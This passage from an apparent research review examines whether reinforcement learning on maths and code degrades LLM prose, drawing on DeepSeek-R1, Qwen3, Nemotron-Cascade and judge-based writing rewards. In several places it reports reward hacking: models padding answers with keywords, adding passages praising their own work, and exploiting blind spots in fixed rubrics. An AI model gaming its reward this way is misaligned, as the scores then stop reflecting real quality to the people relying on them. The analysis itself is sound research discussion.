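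Researchers could test this by saving a teacher model before and after RLVR, having each version answer the same prompts, and training a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers. If the copy trained on answers from the teacher saved after RLVR wrote flatter stories, RLVR would be at least part of the cause, even though the damage appeared during imitation training.

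## Whether mixing in other training repairs the losses

A model trained only on maths and code would make a poor assistant, so developers nearly always add other material before, during or after RLVR. Their reports often show a score that falls at one stage and rises again at a later one. The loss in these cases wasn't permanent, but the cause of the recovery is usually unclear because the later stage changes several things at once. Isolating the effect of one change requires comparing training with and without it.

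### Ways to combine training

The simplest method is to put everything into one training run, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. Each batch can contain maths problems, programming problems and chat requests, each kind with its own reward. Developers can also train on one subject at a time, as Wang, Lee and colleagues did with two sizes of NVIDIA model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). Or they can train a separate copy of the model on each subject and combine the copies afterwards, either by averaging their parameters (merging) or by having one model learn from all of them (distillation). Merging takes little compute but dilutes what each copy learned. If maths training raises a parameter from 1.0 to 1.4 and chat training leaves it at 1.0, the average is 1.2, so the merged model keeps only half of the change.

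When a model is trained on one subject after another, the order can matter because a later stage may overwrite an earlier one. Suppose a model can write long or short answers but hasn't learned which kind suits which question. Long answers get 80% of maths problems right and satisfy 40% of chat users, while short ones get 50% right and satisfy 70%. If chat training comes last, the model shifts towards short answers everywhere and ends with 50% in maths and 70% in chat. If maths comes last, it ends with 80% and 40%. In an evenly mixed run, a general shift towards long answers gains 30 points in maths and loses 30 in chat, so it brings no net gain. The model can still raise its reward by writing long answers to maths problems and short ones to chat requests, which would give it 80% and 70%.

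Training on one subject can also help a model learn another. If a model answers science problems correctly 1% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight answers will contain a right one for GRPO to reinforce. If maths training has already raised its success rate on them to 20%, about 83% of the groups will. The model then learns much more from the same science problems than it would have before the maths training.

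### One checkable subject after another

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of training domains matters, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model. The model was trained with GRPO on 5,000 problems each in maths, science, logic and puzzles. After training on science alone, it scored 38.3 on GPQA, but further training on maths cut this to 25.4. It also scored 5 points lower in maths than a model trained only on maths. When it trained on maths first and then science, it scored 40.8 on science and lost nothing in maths.

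They also tried every order of three subjects, and a single run that mixed all three. These are some of the results.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Maths, then science, then logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
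| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

Overwriting can't explain the worst result in the table, because logic came last in that training order and the model still scored 24 points lower on logic than the model trained on logic alone. Something in the earlier stages must have made logic harder to learn, but Yang and colleagues don't offer a mechanism. The mixed run had the best average, though it scored about 2 points lower in maths than the model trained on maths alone. When they used puzzles instead of logic, mixing again gave the best average, with a drop of about 3 points in maths.

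The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The model trained only on logic scores 97.7 in one part of the paper and 88.1 in another, and the maths-only model scores 66.3 and 82.8, apparently on the same tests. These gaps are larger than many of the effects of training order. The science scores are also ambiguous. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the untrained model scored only about 10%, presumably because it often didn't answer in the expected form. After the maths stage, the model may have forgotten some science, or it may have answered with a letter less often.

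Other small experiments found less interference. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes training copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on one category of automatically generated problems and testing them on others. Most scores rose, with algebra gaining 29 points after training on algorithms, and the few losses were all below 2.5 points. The chat model could already present an answer before this training, so there was less to disrupt.

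A program can check the answers in all of these subjects, so the experiments show that one kind of RLVR can interfere with another, and that mixing can prevent some of that interference. They do not show that mixing in chat or writing restores good prose.

### DeepSeek-R1's later stages

DeepSeek added chat and writing to the training. After the readable examples and the first stage of reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and general examples. It produced the reasoning examples by rejection sampling, in which a model writes several solutions and the developers keep the good ones. A second stage of reinforcement learning then combined the usual verifiers with two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The figures below are from *DeepSeek-R1*.

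| Test | Before these stages | After SFT with general examples | After the second RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| SimpleQA (share right) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (share right) | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

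The model lost about 4 points on ArenaHard in the first stage of reinforcement learning, but ended up 19 points above its score before these stages. Its maths and code scores also improved, so they show no loss from adding general data. But both later stages also included more reasoning problems, which may have hidden a loss. The model might have done even better at maths without the general data.

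Preference rewards probably caused most of the improvement in chat. DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. Scores from step 1,300 would have separated their effect from that of more maths and code, but DeepSeek published scores only for the start and end of the stage. The best available evidence is the first stage, which focused on reasoning and had little overall effect on chat. More reasoning problems are therefore unlikely to have produced gains of 17 and 25 points.

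The improvement on ArenaHard may overstate how much better the answers became. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and had DeepSeek-V3 choose the better answer in each pair using ArenaHard's prompt format. The language model was therefore trained to produce answers preferred by a judge with much the same instructions as the test's judge. DeepSeek tried to limit simpler biases, for example by presenting the answers in random order and matching the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. It also kept training with this reward model short because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answers getting better.

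General training had little effect on factual recall. One SimpleQA score rose by 2 points over the two stages and the other fell slightly. The earlier reasoning stage had a much larger effect, raising the English score from 17.8 to 28.2. This doesn't fit well with the view that maths and code training makes models forget facts. But these scores count only right answers, so the model may have gained partly by guessing more often.

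### General training in Qwen3 and Olmo 3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence for the largest, 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning on just 3,995 problems raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. The developers then fine-tuned it to answer with or without a reasoning trace, using reasoning examples the model had written itself to protect its reasoning. This precaution is sensible if *RL's Razor* is right that training on a model's own answers changes the model less.

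A final stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 general tasks, with three kinds of reward:

- Fixed rules scored requirements such as format.
- A language model compared answers to some questions with a reference answer.
- A reward model trained on human preferences scored open-ended requests, where the aim was a more helpful, engaging and natural style.

The finished model scored 85.7 on AIME 2024, slightly higher than before the two general stages. This is some evidence that those stages did not weaken its reasoning, but it comes from one competition with 30 problems, and a gain in one stage could hide a loss in the other. Qwen also later replaced its combined models with separate reasoning and chat versions. Wang and colleagues point out that the new reasoning versions reasoned significantly better than the combined ones. Combining the two in one model may therefore have weakened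 its reasoning, although the replacements were also newer and may have had better training in other ways.

Olmo 3 is harder to use as evidence of repair. The Think model's RLVR stage includes general chat from the start, so there is no earlier loss for the chat prompts to reverse. The closest comparison is among the models trained by pure reinforcement learning. Their stories stayed varied whether the reward was narrow or mixed, so mixing had no visible damage to repair.

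Running Ravulapalli and Chadha's recall test on the version of Olmo 3 trained on the general mixture would be more useful. The code-only version seemed to get worse on that test, so the result would show whether mixing prevents that loss.

### Nemotron-Cascade's scores after each stage

Wang and colleagues tested their models after every stage, which makes it clearer where losses and recoveries occurred. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on a wide range of examples, many written by a version of DeepSeek-R1. They then used RLHF, followed by separate RLVR stages for following instructions, maths, competitive programming and software engineering. The RL stages had no KL penalty. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

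| After | IFEval | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.3 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 45.5 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| Instruction RL | 83.3 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Maths RL | 84.7 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| Code RL | 83.1 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 71.0 |
| Software engineering RL | 83.7 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 71.4 |

The largest loss in the table came from preference training. RLHF lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score by 21 points. The other 8-billion-parameter model, which can answer with or without reasoning, also lost about 21 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 14. Wang and colleagues think the reward model gave higher scores to qualities that people like even when these conflicted with a strict instruction, as when a fuller answer might break a word limit. Training with a verifier then raised all three models well above their original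 scores.

This is fairly good evidence that the instruction stage caused the recovery, because that stage concentrated on the ability that had declined. Additional reinforcement learning alone seems unlikely to explain it, since the later maths, code and software stages never changed any model's IFEval score by more than 3 points.

The repair had a price in chat. ArenaHard fell by 2 to 4 points in the instruction stage, and none of the models returned to its score after RLHF. The cause is easy to see in Wang and colleagues' example of a request for a summary within 300 words. A bad summary of 250 words gets full marks from the verifier. In early experiments, using the verifier alone had made chat worse, so for the reasoning models they also rewarded quality:

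reward = 1 + 1/(1 + e^(−z)) if the answer meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise.

Here z is how many standard deviations the answer's preference score lies above its group's average. An answer of average quality that follows the instructions gets 1.5, and one a standard deviation better gets 1.73. An answer that doesn't follow them gets 0, however well written. If all eight answers follow the instructions, the model would learn nothing from the verifier alone, but with this reward the better answers still earn more. Training with this reward limited the drop in ArenaHard scores but didn't prevent it.

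After that, the maths, code and software stages made little difference to chat. Over all three stages, the ArenaHard scores of the three models fell by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points, which Wang and colleagues reasonably attribute to chance. None of these stages rewarded good conversation, so if rewarding maths and code seriously harmed chat by itself, the harm should have shown up here. The instruction stage probably did more harm because its prompts are ordinary requests, so its reward competes directly with people's preferences about how to answer them.

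These results can't rule out faults that the models had already picked up by imitating a reasoning model. ArenaHard measures which answer a GPT-4 judge prefers, so it may not reveal a gradual change in style.

General training helped reasoning more than it harmed it. RLHF raised LiveCodeBench scores by about 10 points, although its prompts contained no programming problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to less repetition and padding, which left more of the limited space for useful reasoning. They had removed maths problems from the RLHF prompts because including them had lowered AIME 2025 scores by 2%. This small comparison, of a kind most recipes lack, suggests that applying a preference reward to maths answers can make a model worse at maths.

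The order of the stages mattered too. For the model whose reasoning can be switched off, Wang and colleagues got much worse results when instruction training came before RLHF. They first put RLHF after maths and code training, but found that maths training worked better on a model that had already been through RLHF. They don't give scores for the reversed orders, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were.

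### Specialists as teachers

NVIDIA changed its method in the next version. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that scores can fall as models train on more complex tasks, and they use distillation to recover them. They take the copy of the model that did best in each subject during the sequence of stages, then use these copies as teachers for a single model.

In this method, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and training compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give each token. Suppose the student gives a token a 40% chance. If the teacher gives it 80%, the logarithm of the ratio is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10%, the logarithm is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. The average of these logarithms over the student's answers is the KL divergence with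 the sign reversed, so training brings the student closer to the teacher.

When earlier copies of a model are distilled into the current one, the teacher can correct one phrase and leave the rest of the answer alone, which GRPO can't do. Distillation also needs no verifier, so a copy saved when the model was good at chat could teach chat directly. And since earlier copies write much as the student does, the student should need only small changes. But distillation can restore only what some saved copy had, so it won't produce good stories if every copy writes dull ones.

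The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a similar method for making small models, with larger Qwen3 models as the teachers. In preliminary tests, this method gave better results than putting a small model through all four training stages, and it took a tenth of the computing time. So one model can pick up a combination of skills from another without repeating all the stages. But the small models were learning from stronger ones rather than recovering abilities they had lost.

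*Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes its distillation as an efficient way to recover lost scores. The finished model's results can't confirm this, because NVIDIA also rebuilt the fine-tuning data and added many more reinforcement learning tasks.

### Writing scores in the finished models

Most of the general tests in these recipes don't measure performance on tasks whose answers can't be checked. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow rules, and SimpleQA's questions have known answers. ArenaHard and AlpacaEval come closer because a language model judges open-ended answers, but many of their prompts are requests for information or technical help rather than good prose.

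Two of the recipes have separate scores for creative writing. The largest Qwen3 model scored 84.6 on one such test with reasoning on and 80.4 with it off, so writing out a reasoning trace didn't lower the judge's rating of its stories. But this comparison can't show the effect of maths training.

NVIDIA's result allows a more useful comparison, because Nemotron-Cascade 2 and another NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Nano, share the same base model.

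| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.1 | 92.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| ArenaHard v2, creative writing | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| BFCL v4 (using tools) | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| WMT24++ (translation) | 86.2 | 84.1 |

The newer model is much better at code and also scores 15 points higher for creative writing, which counts against the claim that better code always means worse prose. The comparison can't show which part of the training improved the writing, because the two models differ in nearly everything after pretraining. The newer model's fine-tuning data included creative writing and role-playing, and its later training included RLHF. Either could have taught it what a judge likes in a story.

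## Rewards for work that has no checkable answer

Rewards for accurate facts and honest confidence still depend on something a program can look up, such as a known answer or a passage from Wikipedia. There is nothing like this for a short story, so developers who want to reward good stories need a substitute for the verifier. Most use a language model as the judge, which may check the story against a list of criteria, take key words from a good example, or choose the better of two stories.

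### From a list of criteria to a reward

A rubric reward starts with a written list of criteria, each with a weight. Suppose the task is to write a letter telling a tenant that the rent is going up, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The letter gives the new rent and the date it starts (weight 3).
- It explains the increase in plain language (weight 2).
- It is polite without gushing (weight 1).

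The model writes several letters, a judge model decides which criteria each one meets, and a program computes

reward = weights of the criteria met / total of all the weights.

| Letter | Rent and date | Explanation | Politeness | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 0.83 | +0.17 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| D | No | No | Yes | 0.17 | −0.50 |

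The advantage here is simply the distance from the average reward of 0.67.

This reward gives credit for partial success, but it doesn't measure anything that isn't on the list. Letter C gets full marks even if it is full of clichés. Once every letter meets all three criteria, the model stops learning, however clumsy the letters are.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Rubrics as Rewards, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score between 0 and 1 instead of marking each criterion separately.

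### Rewards from reference texts

RLVRR, the method in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses example answers prepared in advance, so it needs no judge model during training. GPT-4o-mini wrote example answers to each prompt, listed their key points and picked out short keywords for each point. It also wrote small programs to check style, such as length and formatting. RLVRR averages a content score and a style score.

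For each key point, the content score is the number of keywords that appear in the same order as in the example, divided by the length of the longer of the two keyword lists. Suppose the example letter uses the keywords "rent", "£900" and "1 March", in that order. A letter that uses them in the order "£900", "rent", "1 March" has two in the right order and scores 2/3. Repeating all three in order lowers the score from 3/3 to 3/6.

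When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long answers to fit in as many as possible. Its average score on five tests of chat and instruction-following fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Replacing a judge model with fixed rules therefore doesn't eliminate reward hacking.

They also combined RLVRR with ordinary maths training, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model.

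| Training | Maths, average of six tests | Open-ended, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 maths problems, right-or-wrong reward | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 open-ended prompts, RLVRR | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| 5,000 of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| 5,000 of each, with a learned reward model for the open-ended half | 50.4 | 28.2 |

The mixed run matched the maths-only run's average with half as many maths problems, although it scored 2.7 points lower on a set of olympiad problems. Maths training alone also more than doubled the open-ended score, probably because it taught the base model to give orderly answers. But the open-ended results are weak evidence about prose, because no people judged them and two of the five tests measure instruction-following. RLVRR also rewards a model for covering the same points as GPT-4o-mini in a similar format, which an original writer wouldn't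 always do.

### Rewards from comparing two answers

Judging which of two stories is better may be easier than giving either one a mark. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge model that reads two pieces of writing, draws up criteria to suit them, criticises both and marks each out of 10. When the judge is used to train a writing model, one answer from each group the model writes is picked at random as the standard. Answers that beat it get a reward of +1 and the others get −1. The standard rises as the model improves, because it always comes from the model's latest work.

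They compared this with an ordinary reward model, which scores each answer by itself. Both runs started from Qwen3-32B-Base, with no imitation stage.

| Result | Ordinary reward model | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, a public test (out of 10) | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| The developers' own writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Average length of an answer | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of needless explanation | 417 | 58 |

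Training with the ordinary reward model had led the writing model to add long passages about how well it had met the request. Some of its answers during training were gibberish. It still got the highest score of all the models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, on WritingBench, which also uses a model as its judge. It scored low on the developers' own test, which used a separate reward model trained on human judgements of answers to the same prompts.

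Human raters evaluated only Writing-R1, which had learned by imitation before it trained with the pairwise judge. On 166 prompts, they preferred it to its starting point 47 times, preferred the starting point 13 times and saw no difference 106 times. They also preferred it to a version trained with the ordinary reward model, by 28 to 18 with 120 ties, but that difference could easily be chance. So the pairwise judge seems to have prevented obvious damage when training began from a base model, but to have mattered much less after imitation. Jia and colleagues tested the trained models only on writing, so their results don't show whether reasoning suffered.

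### Why a fixed rubric gets exploited

Motwani and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained to follow instructions, and trained it to write short fiction, using a fixed rubric to set its reward. The reward rose almost to the maximum, but the model's stories didn't consistently win more often when compared with the original model's. They also became more repetitive, and one had a string of stray symbols in its first sentence.

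The likely reason is that any judge has blind spots. At first, the easiest way for the model to raise its score is to fix real faults, such as a plot that makes no sense. Once it has fixed most of them, it can raise its score more by exploiting the blind spots. In a separate experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

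Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. There are 13 in all, starting with whether the story fits the prompt and ending with originality. The newest criterion gets half of the weight and the older ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares each of eight stories with the other seven on every active criterion. If three criteria are active and a story wins six comparisons on the newest and three on each of the others, its reward is

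0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 = 0.64.

The average reward in a group should always be 0.5, so the rewards can't all rise to the maximum and leave the model with nothing to learn. A trick that makes one story beat the others still earns a higher reward, but the target changes before the model has much time to perfect the trick.

They also applied the method to HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. The table gives the fiction win rate against the original model, judged by GPT-5.2, and the improvement in the HealthBench score. The last column covers only the criteria that several medical professionals had approved.

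| Reward | Fiction | HealthBench | HealthBench, approved criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, single score | 57.5% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise | 69.6% | – | – |
| Changing rubric, single score | 55.7% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Changing rubric, pairwise | 73.9% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

In fiction, most of the improvement came from comparing stories in pairs, and changing the criteria added only about 4 points. On another fiction test, the fixed pairwise rubric did slightly better than the full method (82.0 against 80.9). For health questions, changing the criteria mattered more. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can easily check whether a single answer lists a drug's side effects, whereas the clarity of a plot is easier to compare than to score. But they drew the 13 health criteria partly from HealthBench's marking rubrics, which probably helped all the versions trained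 on them.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and longer stories had no clear advantage. This is the best evidence in these studies that a reward from a judge model can improve prose. But the annotators didn't read stories from the fixed-rubric model, so the evidence that changing the criteria helps comes only from model judges. Motwani and colleagues give no maths scores for the trained models.

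### Reasoning models as writers

In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested how much reasoning helps with writing by comparing three pairs of models on two writing tests and two maths tests. Each cell gives the score without reasoning, then with it.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 and R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 78.2 → 79.1 | 71.2 → 71.8 | 78.8 → 79.0 |
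| HelloBench (long texts) | 79.8 → 80.4 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 77.4 → 78.0 |
| MATH-500 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 92.2 → 98.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 → 73.9 | 20.9 → 67.3 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Reasoning raised the AIME scores by 44 to 49 points and the writing scores by less than one point. If training for maths had badly damaged these models' writing, the reasoning versions should have had lower writing scores. But the Qwen3-8B pair is one model with its reasoning on or off, so it doesn't show what training did. Models also judged all the writing, and Jia and colleagues' padded answers got the highest score on WritingBench.

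The reasoning traces suggest that the gain was so small because the models rarely reconsidered their writing. They mostly planned it, whereas in maths they often checked their work and went back to correct it. Liu and colleagues therefore built examples in which one model writes a draft and a judge criticises it against a rubric. The first model then restates the criticism as its own second thoughts and revises the draft. They kept a revision only if the judge's score rose, and used 3,000 of these examples for supervised fine-tuning.

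In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge compares the final answer with a strong reference, scoring a win 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. It also marks each revision +1 if the fault was real, the remedy was sensible and the final text carried it out, and −1 otherwise. By the printed formula, the revision mark makes up three-quarters of the total unless the answer loses. An answer that beats the reference after bad revisions would then get 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, less than the 0 for a losing answer. Judging by the description of the weight, the formula may have the two shares reversed.

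The results below are for Qwen3-8B, which scored 71.8 on WritingBench before training.

| Training | WritingBench | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 78.8 | 66.8 | 59.6 |
| The same, then RL on writing | 80.2 | 65.5 | 58.3 |
| SFT on drafts and revisions | 80.7 | 67.8 | 60.4 |
| The same, then RL with marks for revisions | 83.8 | 64.8 | 59.2 |

Liu and colleagues are roughly right that the method doesn't harm general abilities, but both reasoning scores fell in both reinforcement learning runs, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Any one of these falls could be chance, since 3 points on AIME is about one problem, though all four scores falling suggests a small real decline.

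People played only a minor part in this study. Three experts reviewed the judges' marks and reasons for 100 sampled cases and agreed with about 90% of them, but it is easier to agree with a mark and its explanation than to arrive at the same mark independently. People did not compare the trained models' writing.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

The main objection to these methods is that they replace the missing verifier with a judge model's preferences. The model then learns to produce what the judge scores highly, which may only replace one loss of quality with another. Jia and colleagues' padded answers are an example. A subtler risk is formulaic prose. Motwani and colleagues' rubric rewards an engaging opening, sensory detail and an ending that leaves the reader curious. These are reasonable goals for one story, but a model rewarded for meeting them every time may keep writing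 the same kind of story.

Their annotators compared two stories at a time, which can't easily reveal this. The trained model kept 93% of its original entropy, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric, but stories worded differently can still have similar plots.

Defenders of judge models reply that judging is easier than writing. Many readers can recognise a good story but couldn't write one, because a writer has to find it among a vast number of possible stories. Motwani and colleagues put this into a formula. If the judge is equally accurate on every pair, the average gain from letting it choose between two stories is

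average difference in quality × (chance of choosing the better story − 0.5).

If two stories differ in quality by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that picks the better one 60% of the time raises the average quality by 0.02 compared with picking at random. A judge that is right 45% of the time lowers it by 0.01. If the model's stories are all equally good, using a judge doesn't improve the result.

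As a test of this, Qwen3-4B wrote several stories and chose the best. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a typical one more than half of the time, and did so more often when there were more stories to choose from. A larger Qwen model gained more from choosing. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 might simply share the same taste, so the human comparisons are stronger evidence. The small model learned from its own judgements, without a stronger judge, and people still preferred the result.

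Other evidence suggests that models are poor judges of writing. Jia and colleagues' judge model, which compares two answers, agreed with recorded preferences on 57.5% of pairs of creative writing and 54.8% of pairs of everyday writing, such as messages to friends. Guessing would score 50%. The same model agreed on 87.4% of pairs in a general test of chat, reasoning and safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on both writing sets, at 53.0% and 46.8%, and tended to favour whichever answer came first.

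According to the formula, even a judge that is right 57.5% of the time can help, as long as training doesn't teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to whether the model will learn to do this. The ordinary reward model agreed with more of the recorded preferences than the pairwise judge did (64.7% against 62.8%), but only training with the ordinary reward model led to padding.

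People don't fully agree about good writing either. Agreement among Motwani and colleagues' annotators was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes rubrics aligned with human experts. These might improve the judge's assessments, but a model could still learn to exploit them.

### What this means for the built-in view

These results count against the strong reading of the built-in view, but not decisively. Jiang and colleagues improved maths and open-ended answers in the same run, and Liu and colleagues raised a reasoning model's writing score by 12 points with only a small apparent loss in reasoning. Neither study had people judge the finished writing. The studies by Jia and by Motwani did, but they gave no maths scores. So none of the four shows that a model can write prose people prefer and also keep its reasoning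 ability. They also don't show that a loss of style through RLVR can be reversed, because none started from a model known to have had such a loss.

The weaker reading fits better, since writing improved when the reward covered it. But a maths verifier stays reliable however long training continues, because a wrong answer never becomes right, while a fixed judge of prose may become misleading within a few hundred steps. Developers can therefore train models much further on maths than on prose, and writing could fall behind even if maths rewards do it no harm. This would explain slow progress in writing, but not a decline.

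A better reward for prose can also take much more computation. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so comparing them on 13 active criteria takes 364 comparisons for each prompt, whereas a maths verifier makes eight quick checks. RLVRR, by contrast, adds less than 1% to training time compared with random rewards, but it rewards resemblance to an example. If good prose needs the kind of reward that takes more computation, Lambert's doubt that any developer would pay for it becomes more plausible.
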